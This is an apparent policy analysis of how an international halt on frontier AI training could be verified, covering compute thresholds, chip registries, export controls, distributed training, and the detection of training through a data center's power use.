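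A company with a popular chatbot would pass that point quickly, which supports Pistillo and Villalobos's suspicion that the route may be uneconomic. A military program or a small group planning a cyberattack might never reach it, so the commercial argument is weakest for some of the uses that would most worry other states.

None of the three rules counts inference. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. But a halt has to take effect before or during training, when nobody knows how heavily the developer will later use the model. Tools raise a similar difficulty because they can improve a model without any additional training. Epoch gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, which makes a model a much better programmer by giving it access to external tools and databases.

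| Source of capability | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Included | Unclear | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included | Not included | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of the same model | Probably included | Unclear | Included |
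| Inference | Not included | Not included | Not included |

### How fast does a fixed limit erode?

Even if all training compute were counted, a fixed limit would allow more capable models as algorithms became more efficient. Published estimates put the improvement at about threefold, sixfold, or 16- to 60-fold a year. The table applies these estimates to a limit of 10^26 FLOP over two years. The third column gives the limit that would then permit the same capability as 10^26 FLOP does today, and the last column gives the number of H100 chips needed to reach that limit in 90 days at 40% utilization.

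| Gain per year | Gain over two years | Equivalent limit after two years | H100 chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 1.1 x 10^25 FLOP | about 3,600 |
| 6x | 36x | 2.8 x 10^24 FLOP | about 900 |
| 16x | 256x | 3.9 x 10^23 FLOP | about 130 |
| 60x | 3,600x | 2.8 x 10^22 FLOP | about 9 |

Today's run would need about 32,000 chips. At the low rate, the parties could keep up by cutting the limit to a ninth of its previous level every two years. At the high rate, no limit on compute would work for long, because a run would eventually need only nine chips, too few for anyone to find by searching the world.

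The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. Those near the low end measure how much pre-training compute it takes to reach a fixed loss, which leaves out most of the gains from reinforcement learning and distillation. The highest estimates use a fixed score on broad capability tests instead, so they include those gains, along with gains from any tuning that helps a model more on the tests than in real use.

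The estimates also differ in whose progress they track. Matching a level that someone else has already reached takes much less compute, because the leader's model can be used as a teacher. The highest rates describe this catching up. If a halt held, developers would run out of stronger teachers, so I expect progress beyond today's best models would be closer to the lower rates. But the number of actors able to reproduce today's best models would still grow very quickly.

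### Critics and defenders

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute limits are shortsighted because the link between training compute and risk is unstable, according to Ansari's summary. She also argued that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. The law scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, says a limit encourages companies to optimize models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. The o1 and GPT-5 cases, which both came after Hooker's paper, support her argument.

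Defenders of compute limits make a more modest claim than the one critics attack. Epoch AI accepts that compute is becoming a worse proxy for capability, but notes that it is comparable across companies. It also expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. If so, a limit can still serve as a filter for the most capable models.

However, a limit used as a filter needs different updates from one used for a halt. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), recommend raising the EU limit to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. That makes sense for a rule that should apply only to the few leading models, because the leaders use more compute every year. A limit meant to hold capability down has to be lowered over time. If parties borrowed both a limit and its method of updating from existing law,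 each update would weaken the halt.

### Checking a declared total

According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own reports of their compute, and none has an independent technical way to check them. Three methods could provide such a check, and each detects a different false claim.

The simplest method uses records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as the type of chips a customer rented and for how many hours. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the compute the customer could have used on them. The example run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, in which the chips could perform at most 2.5 x 10^26 operations. Ansari rates this method as usable now. However, one provider's records don't cover a customer's use of other providers, or chips that a developer owns itself.

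Accounting for chip time narrows the range. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, describe comparing the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour x utilization).

Inspectors have to estimate utilization, and their conclusions depend heavily on that estimate. Developers commonly reach about 50% in training. At that rate, the example run accounts for 56 million of its 69 million chip-hours and leaves about 14 million unexplained, enough for another 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP. But the developer may be honest and have run its chips at 40%. If inspectors assume 40% to avoid this false alarm, a developer that secretly reaches 50% can hide the same 2.5 x 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter of a 10^26 limit and more than the entire EU limit.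 Inspectors could probably tell a run of 10^26 FLOP from one twice as large, but not from one 20% larger.

Re-running samples tests whether the declared work produced the declared model. Developers save snapshots of the model, called checkpoints, during training. An inspector can pick neighboring checkpoints at random, repeat the segment of training between them on trusted chips, and see whether the result approximately matches the later checkpoint. If a tenth of the segments are false, 30 samples will find at least one about 96% of the time. But if the developer has joined records from two different runs, only the segment at the join may be false, and 30 samples from 1,000 segments would find it just 3% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as checking whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it saw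 most recently.

Requiring developers to train on data in a random order is another strong defense, because it prevents them from arranging the data to fake a result. But it doesn't work when the model generates its own data as it trains, as it often does in reinforcement learning. So the kind of training that yields the most capability per operation is also among the hardest to check. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could instead examine how the model generated the data.

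To protect secrets, the inspectors could do the re-running on a small cluster that they supply and operate, while the developer controls what leaves the building, ideally only a verdict. This is one way to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, as the War on the Rocks article called for.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

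| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of the code and data they ran | Basic features exist, but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate chip use, and trusted chips re-run samples | Unsolved problems in turning readings into operations |
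| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about declared work | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies look for violations themselves | Exists already |

The layers are useful together because a developer that defeats one may expose itself to another. For example, tampering with chips takes engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Each layer also has to cover four tasks: checking that declared work is described accurately, checking that it follows the rules, finding undeclared work on known clusters, and finding unknown clusters. A violator will exploit whichever task inspectors perform worst, so doing the other three well adds little.

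The three layers that depend on people are closest to being ready for use. Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. In 2023, whistleblowers contributed to roughly $2 billion in fines by the US securities regulator. But a state could restrict a secret project to a small, loyal and closely watched team, and AI that automates research would make such a team easier to assemble. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how reliable these layers are.

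The technical layers are much further from being ready. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But researchers have repeatedly broken comparable protections. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that people will be able to get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially.

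A counter built into each chip would be the most direct check on training compute. The H100 already counts its operations, but its counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread, for a total of at least five and a half years. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would by then need about 80 H100s for 90 days, but Baker and colleagues designed their layers to monitor thousands of chips at a time.

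## How hard is it to get around a limit on chips?

A secure counter in every chip is years away, but inspectors could already visit a data center and compare the serial numbers of its chips with a list of sales.

### Why a count is possible, and how accurate it has to be

Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all the advanced ones. A regulator with access to their production and sales records would know roughly how many chips exist and who first bought them. US policy also helps keep the number of suppliers outside China small. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, warned that using advanced Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend "risks violating" its rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). For chips made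 in China, a halt would depend on Beijing opening its factories' records.

A chip registry has to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues use a figure of four million H100s. Losing track of 1% of them would leave 40,000 chips unaccounted for, more than the roughly 32,000 needed for the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Over two years, the same run would need about 4,000 chips, or 0.1% of the total.

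A chip count also measures what an actor could do, not what it is doing. A company with 100,000 chips serving customers could move them to a training run without buying or shipping anything. A limit low enough to rule that out would also stop ordinary cloud companies, causing many false alarms. Limits on the size of a single cluster do less harm to such companies but are easier to get around.

### Redesigned chips: the US export limits

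Nvidia's reaction to US export controls is the nearest thing to a field experiment on redesigning chips to get around a limit. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, dated October 7, 2022, began US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license if it both had a processing performance of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

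A chip's processing performance is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its processing performance is about 990 x 16 = 15,840. The older A100 reaches 4,992. Both chips also met the limit on data exchange.

The rule applied only to chips above both limits, so Nvidia had to get below just one. It sold China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing performance but with links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second.

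DeepSeek showed that this sacrificed little. In December 2024 the company released V3, a language model that it said was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. It had trained V3 with about 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP on 2,048 H800s, in roughly 2.8 million chip-hours. Under the round assumptions in the example run, that much compute would take about 2.3 million chip-hours on unrestricted H100s. The comparison makes the H800 look better than it is, because DeepSeek also used lower-precision arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations a second. DeepSeek's engineers also put a lot of work into reducing the traffic between chips. Still, getting around the limit seems to have taken mostly engineering time.

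BIS closed the gap a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on processing performance, now called total processing performance (TPP), and performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Density matters because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the TPP limit. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the strictest category covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covered chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

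Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, putting it just under both of the lower limits. The link speeds below are from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Above 2022 limits? | Above 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
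| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The second redesign reduced capability much more than the first. An H20 has about 15% of the processing performance of an H100, so a developer would need nearly seven times as many for the same training run. But the 2023 limits didn't cover link speed or memory, so Nvidia was able to match or beat the H100 on both. That made the H20 a good chip for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than processing performance.

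BIS made the rule harder to evade after it saw the first evasion, which gives some reason for optimism. But the revision took a year, and it did not affect the H800s that Chinese companies had already bought. Revising a treaty would probably take longer, because several governments would have to agree on the new limit.

Governments can also loosen a limit themselves. The United States required a license to export the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed course within months. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

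A halt could avoid much of the redesign problem by adding up the TPP of every AI chip, however low. An H20 would then count as 0.15 of an H100, and designing a chip to fall just under a threshold would gain nothing. The total would still understate chips that are strong in ways TPP doesn't measure.

These rules limited the kind of chip an actor could buy but not the number. The main attempt to limit quantity was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set caps for many countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule also let exporters send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without an ordinary license. A buyer with several subsidiaries might have tried to collect that allowance several times. The government never enforced the rule, so there is no record of how buyers would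 have responded.

### Smuggled chips

Actors can also move chips secretly without altering them. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

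The United States had strong reasons to track these chips, yet outside analysts could not narrow the number smuggled to within a factor of ten, which suggests that a limit on chips would be hard to verify. If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s and worked as one cluster, even 10,000 of them could complete the 10^26 run in about ten months. In practice they would be spread among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single large run.

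Smuggling doesn't degrade the chips, so its drawbacks are the smugglers' markup, some delay, the loss of the manufacturer's support and the risk of prosecution.

### Rented computing

For several years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could apparently rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it didn't expressly say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power.

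National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips. Import rankings measure rental only indirectly, since some of the chips presumably served local customers and some probably went on to China illegally. But the rankings do show how fast demand moved once a rule applied to the location of the chip and not of its user.

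The US government tightened its position in stages. In May 2025 BIS said that supplying chips to data centers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag for possible military-intelligence or weapons use. In mid-January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but in November it acted without the bill.

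The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to export advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows it will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, in one data center or across linked ones. TechCrunch, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), converts this to about 750 H100s, which is consistent with the H100's TPP of 15,840 (12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 758).

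The rule covers several obvious ways around it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can become subject to a license if the data center starts using them for a restricted customer. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when the direct customer is training a model for a restricted company. If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. A treaty could usefully copy this presumption, which shifts the burden of proof.

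The threshold still allows large training runs. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s would take about four months to perform the 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, and could perform close to 10^25 FLOP in a year. Data centers count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It isn't clear that this would cover one customer renting from several unrelated operators. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. These run on chips that could also train a language model, so an operator could report a customer's training run as recommender work without hiding any chips.

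Nobody knows yet how well the rule works. Data centers that already serve restricted companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license, and BIS is taking comments until January 19. BIS also maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, and that claim may end up in court.

Chip rental is a manageable problem for a halt as long as the host country has joined, because inspectors would count the chips where they are, whoever is using them. A limit on each country's or company's holdings would also need a record of who rents which chips, to stop a party from training abroad on chips counted as someone else's. Malaysia may be starting to lay the groundwork for such records. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

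### One training run across many small sites

If a treaty requires actors to register only clusters above a certain size, a developer can avoid registration by splitting a training run among smaller ones. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, made this point soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. It argued that if the limit per facility is published, an evader knows exactly how small to make each piece. It also pointed out that companies short of electricity, academics short of chips and Chinese developers under export controls would all benefit from splitting runs, so the methods would improve even if nobody wanted to evade a limit.

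Methods for training a model across separate sites have improved. In an ordinary cluster, chips constantly exchange results over links of 400 gigabits a second or more. In the newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) report in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that such methods often cut communication by as much as a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that volunteers and companies trained on chips on several continents, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

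Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates all the sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes chips and nobody is in charge. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, so distributed training is already ordinary practice for large companies. Decentralized training is much further behind, and models trained this way have so far underperformed others of similar size. But regulators would have no obvious party to hold responsible or order to stop.

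*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much an evader would lose by spreading chips across many sites. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that supports an international halt. The simulation limits each site to 16 H100-equivalents, the registration limit in the strictest published treaty proposal, and connects the sites by ordinary internet at 100 megabits a second. It allows the evader up to 740 days because, Rahman argues, progress would slow under a treaty, so a model would take longer to become outdated.

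| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Efficiency | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 80% | 1.3 x 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.3 x 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 60% | 3.3 x 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 37% | 6.4 x 10^24 |
| 3.8 x 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 15% | 1.2 x 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 39% | 2.1 x 10^25 |

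Efficiency is the share of operations that are as useful as they would be in a single cluster. The first column shows operations after subtracting this loss, so the 10^26 run actually performs about 2.5 x 10^26 operations.

Cost rises much faster than compute. Increasing compute tenfold from 10^24 to 10^25 multiplies the cost by about 19, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by about 124. At first the main reason is drift, which means that copies of the model trained on different data learn different things. Averaging the copies loses some of what each has learned, and this loss grows with the number of copies, so efficiency falls from 80% with two sites to 15% with 625.

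Memory then becomes a problem, because each site has to hold a whole copy of the model and 16 chips can only hold a fairly small one. At 10^26 FLOP, the cheapest arrangement joins the sites in pairs, so that each pair holds one larger model. Efficiency recovers to 39%, but the two sites in each pair have to exchange intermediate results over the internet throughout training. Rahman's figures imply that the chips run at about 40% of their peak speed in the smaller configurations and below 3% in this one, presumably because they spend nearly all their time waiting. This slowdown accounts for most of the jump in cost.

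Even this larger model is too small for the compute spent on it. It has 180 billion parameters, while the rules of thumb used for the example run suggest about 0.9 trillion for 10^26 FLOP. The developer therefore trains it on about 51 times as much data as would be ideal for its size, and the later data adds little. Rahman corrects for this with a factor that converts the result into the compute an ideally proportioned model would need for the same quality:

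quality-adjusted compute = operations performed x efficiency x overtraining factor
≈ 2.5 x 10^26 x 0.39 x 0.21 ≈ 2 x 10^25 FLOP.

So the evader performs about 12 operations for every one that counts. Rahman considers the overtraining factor too harsh for moderate cases, since developers often overtrain small models deliberately to make them cheaper to run, but 51 times the ideal amount is not moderate.

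These results support a narrower conclusion than Rahman's claim that distributed training can produce models as capable as the current frontier. For $3.8 billion, the evader gets the equivalent of about 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and a third of its estimate for GPT-5. Better algorithms would make the resulting model stronger than GPT-4, but they would help a centralized developer just as much.

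Dispersal also costs far more than using one hidden cluster. About 4,000 H100s at a single site could complete the 10^26 run in two years, and at Rahman's prices they would cost about $200 million. Dispersal costs 19 times as much for about a fifth of the effective compute. The gap is much smaller at lower compute levels, and Rahman puts the extra cost at about threefold for 10^25 FLOP.

### How far the simulation goes beyond the evidence

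The largest published dispersed training run, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP to train a model of about 73 billion parameters. The model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B with substantially less training data. A dispersed run of 10^24 FLOP would be about twice as large, one of 10^25 about 20 times, and one of 10^26 about 200 times. I therefore treat the $1.6 million figure as close to demonstrated, the $31 million figure as plausible, and the $3.8 billion figure as a rough guess.

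Rahman acknowledges that the simulation relies on extrapolation. Its main efficiency factors come from experiments with models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, but it applies them to models up to 300 times as large and to up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious values for the loss from linking sites into groups, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by about half.

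The simulation makes some assumptions that favor the evader, including that it has enough fresh text for the largest runs, that every site finishes its work on time, and that nobody discovers the project for two years. The largest runs need tens of trillions of tokens, more than developers have so far gathered from the open web. However, most of the efficiency estimates are deliberately pessimistic for the evader, and researchers keep improving the methods. Covenant-72B compressed its communication about nine times more than Rahman's original default setting, with almost no loss of quality.

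Limiting internet speeds would help enforcement only if the limit were very low. Reaching 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million at 100 megabits a second and $119 million at 30. At 10 megabits it costs $2.8 billion, but few governments would hold every household to that speed. Monitoring traffic looks no more promising, because most of it is encrypted and a site training toward 10^25 FLOP would need less than 40 megabits a second, well below the average American download speed.

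### Finding the chips

Dispersing a training run gets around a limit on cluster size but takes more chips in total. The dispersed 10^26 run uses about 75,000 H100s, while the centralized one uses about 4,000. A limit on total holdings therefore makes dispersal a poor strategy for the largest runs, provided that someone can track the holdings. Kryś and colleagues similarly expect export controls to stay relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers use compute without reducing how much they need.

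Rahman rates the available countermeasures separately against states and other actors.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
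| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, and they assume that governments have put each measure in place. Rahman also recommends a limit on the memory of unregistered clusters.

A registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. Location checks would then test whether the chip is where the registry lists it. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be at most

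distance = speed of light x round-trip time / 2

from the server. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometers. Delays on the network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer. Several servers can narrow the area, though probably not to one building. The method therefore seems better suited to noticing that a chip has left the country than to finding a basement with 16 of them. A chip that stops answering is also informative, and a large number going silent at once would alert the authorities.

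Another proposal would make chips stop working unless their owner periodically renews a license. A companion mechanism would allow fast communication only among an approved group of chips. Rahman expects this to block dispersed training. I am less sure, because dispersed training methods are designed to work without fast communication between sites.

Existing chips are the greatest weakness of both proposals. They don't have these mechanisms, and manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware. Training methods that mix different types of chip make this worse, because an evader can combine a legal, tracked cluster with older chips that nobody tracks. The problem lasts until the older chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

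Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and they should work better the more sites an evader uses. If each site has one worker who understands its purpose, and each of these workers has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year, then over two years a project with 34 sites has about a 50% chance of being exposed, and one with 4,706 sites is almost certain to be. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the chance of exposure falls to about 7% for 34 sites, but the larger project is still almost certain to be exposed. Whistleblowers may therefore be a strong defense against a dispersed run at 10^26 FLOP but a weak one at 10^25, where dispersal is also much cheaper.

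The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that the Senate passed in 2026, would create similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports, and Rahman suggests extending them to unauthorized training. Such rewards have much less effect on staff in another country whose government is running the project, so the rating against states is low.

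Inspections don't require an insider to come forward, and finding one site could provide evidence about the others. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year at nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. But training with newer methods can continue after losing some of its sites, so inspectors would have to visit many at once, and 18 visits a year cannot cover thousands of sites.

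Registries are rated medium against states, but that rating probably depends on where the state gets its chips. Foreign manufacturers have records of the chips a country imports, but a country that makes its own can divert them at the factory before any registry lists them. For the simulated run at 10^25 FLOP, 544 chips would be enough.

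## What does a data center's power draw reveal?

A state that makes its own chips can keep some of them off a registry, but it still has to power and cool them. Outsiders can look for signs of both without the state's permission, so power is probably the easiest of the six indicators to estimate from a distance. Finding out what the chips are doing takes much closer access.

### Estimating a site's power from outside

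Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers around the world. In September 2026, its list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put xAI's Colossus 2 first among operating sites at about 946 megawatts. That is 21 times the power of the example run.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts learn of sites from news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units beside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Sites open in stages over months or years, so images can reveal one long before it is fully running. This gives a power limit an advantage over a capability evaluation, which can't be run until there is a model to test.

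Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. The analysts count the cooling units, estimate from the fans and floor space how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit x number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power x peak PUE.

IT power is the power that the servers and their network use. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power to its IT power. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence. For one Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity, while the water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts.

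Other comparisons were less close. Where Epoch had a reference value, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data, so errors at new sites are probably larger. Epoch's additional analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two.

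Suppose a treaty limits each site to 100 megawatts, and these estimates of capacity are too high as often as too low. About one in ten sites with a true capacity of 71 megawatts would appear to be over the limit, and about one in ten with a true capacity of 140 megawatts would appear to be under it. Such an estimate could justify an inspection, but it would be a weak basis for a halt.

Confusing one type of equipment with another causes much larger errors. Epoch's analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size.

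Several independent sources narrow the range of a power estimate. Epoch had six for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Permits for diesel generators often list their number and capacity, and grid operators sometimes announce large new customers. Drones with thermal cameras help show when a site has started running. Much of this evidence exists because American local governments publish permits, so an analyst studying a secretive state would have to rely mostly on images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* draws on Epoch's work and suggests satellite images as one of several ways to verify future AI agreements.

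### What a limit in megawatts misses

Training a model and serving users take comparable amounts of power, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), so a data center's capacity doesn't show which it is doing. The two differ mostly in timing. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while demand from users rises and falls over the day and the week. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of the available power to spare, compared with about 21% for serving users. Hourly electricity records could therefore raise a suspicion that a site is training a model, but not much more. A site that does both kinds of work would show a pattern somewhere in between, and Ansari notes that climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of power. It may also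 be unclear who is using the site, because companies often keep their rental deals secret.

Power is also a rate, so a slower run draws less. A limit on total electricity would close that gap, but inspectors would then have to convert energy into operations:

energy = (energy per operation x operations) + overhead.

A meter shows only a data center's total power draw. The operator influences every factor that determines that total, for example by changing the chips' voltage or the precision of the numbers they process.

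In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power record cannot rule out, as a share of the most the machine could do in the number format its operator declared. From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, their worst-case bound was 1.16, which exceeds 1 because chips work faster in some lower-precision formats. A schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work hid at least 0.41 of the declared format's maximum.

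With the strictest extra checks, which include re-running the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. If that bound also held for the 32,000 chips in the example, it would leave room for about 1.5 x 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than the whole EU limit. An electricity meter can therefore reveal gross violations of a compute limit, but it can't replace an account of how the chips spent their time.

A fixed limit in megawatts also allows more computing as chips improve. Google's entire Omaha site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold in about two years, so the 45 megawatts in the example would power about 87,000 H100-equivalents instead of 32,000. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, the same limit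 would permit about 25 times as much effective compute after two years.

This projection covers a single site where Google already runs several generations of its own chips, so average improvement elsewhere could be slower. The parties could correct for the improvement by restating the limit in H100-equivalents, but then they would need to know which chips are inside the building.

### Can the pattern of power use identify training?

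Training makes a data center's power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern that serving users generally doesn't produce. About once a second, the chips in a large run switch from computing, which takes a lot of power, to exchanging results, which takes less. Thousands of chips switch together, so the total draw can change sharply. Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B caused sudden swings of tens of megawatts across the data center. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that an operator could probably disguise such swings with a small loss of performance. Later experiments suggest that most disguises reduce performance considerably more.

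In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, though it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. They then went through five rounds of inventing disguises and improving the classifier, and tested it on disguises it had not seen. Accuracy was at least 90% for 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise but ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. These results assume that the operator can't falsify the readings, but the operator controls the software that reports them, so the method needs secure hardware that isn't ready.

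Inspectors can avoid that problem by using their own probe. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip's power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw at each step, when the chip updates the model's parameters.

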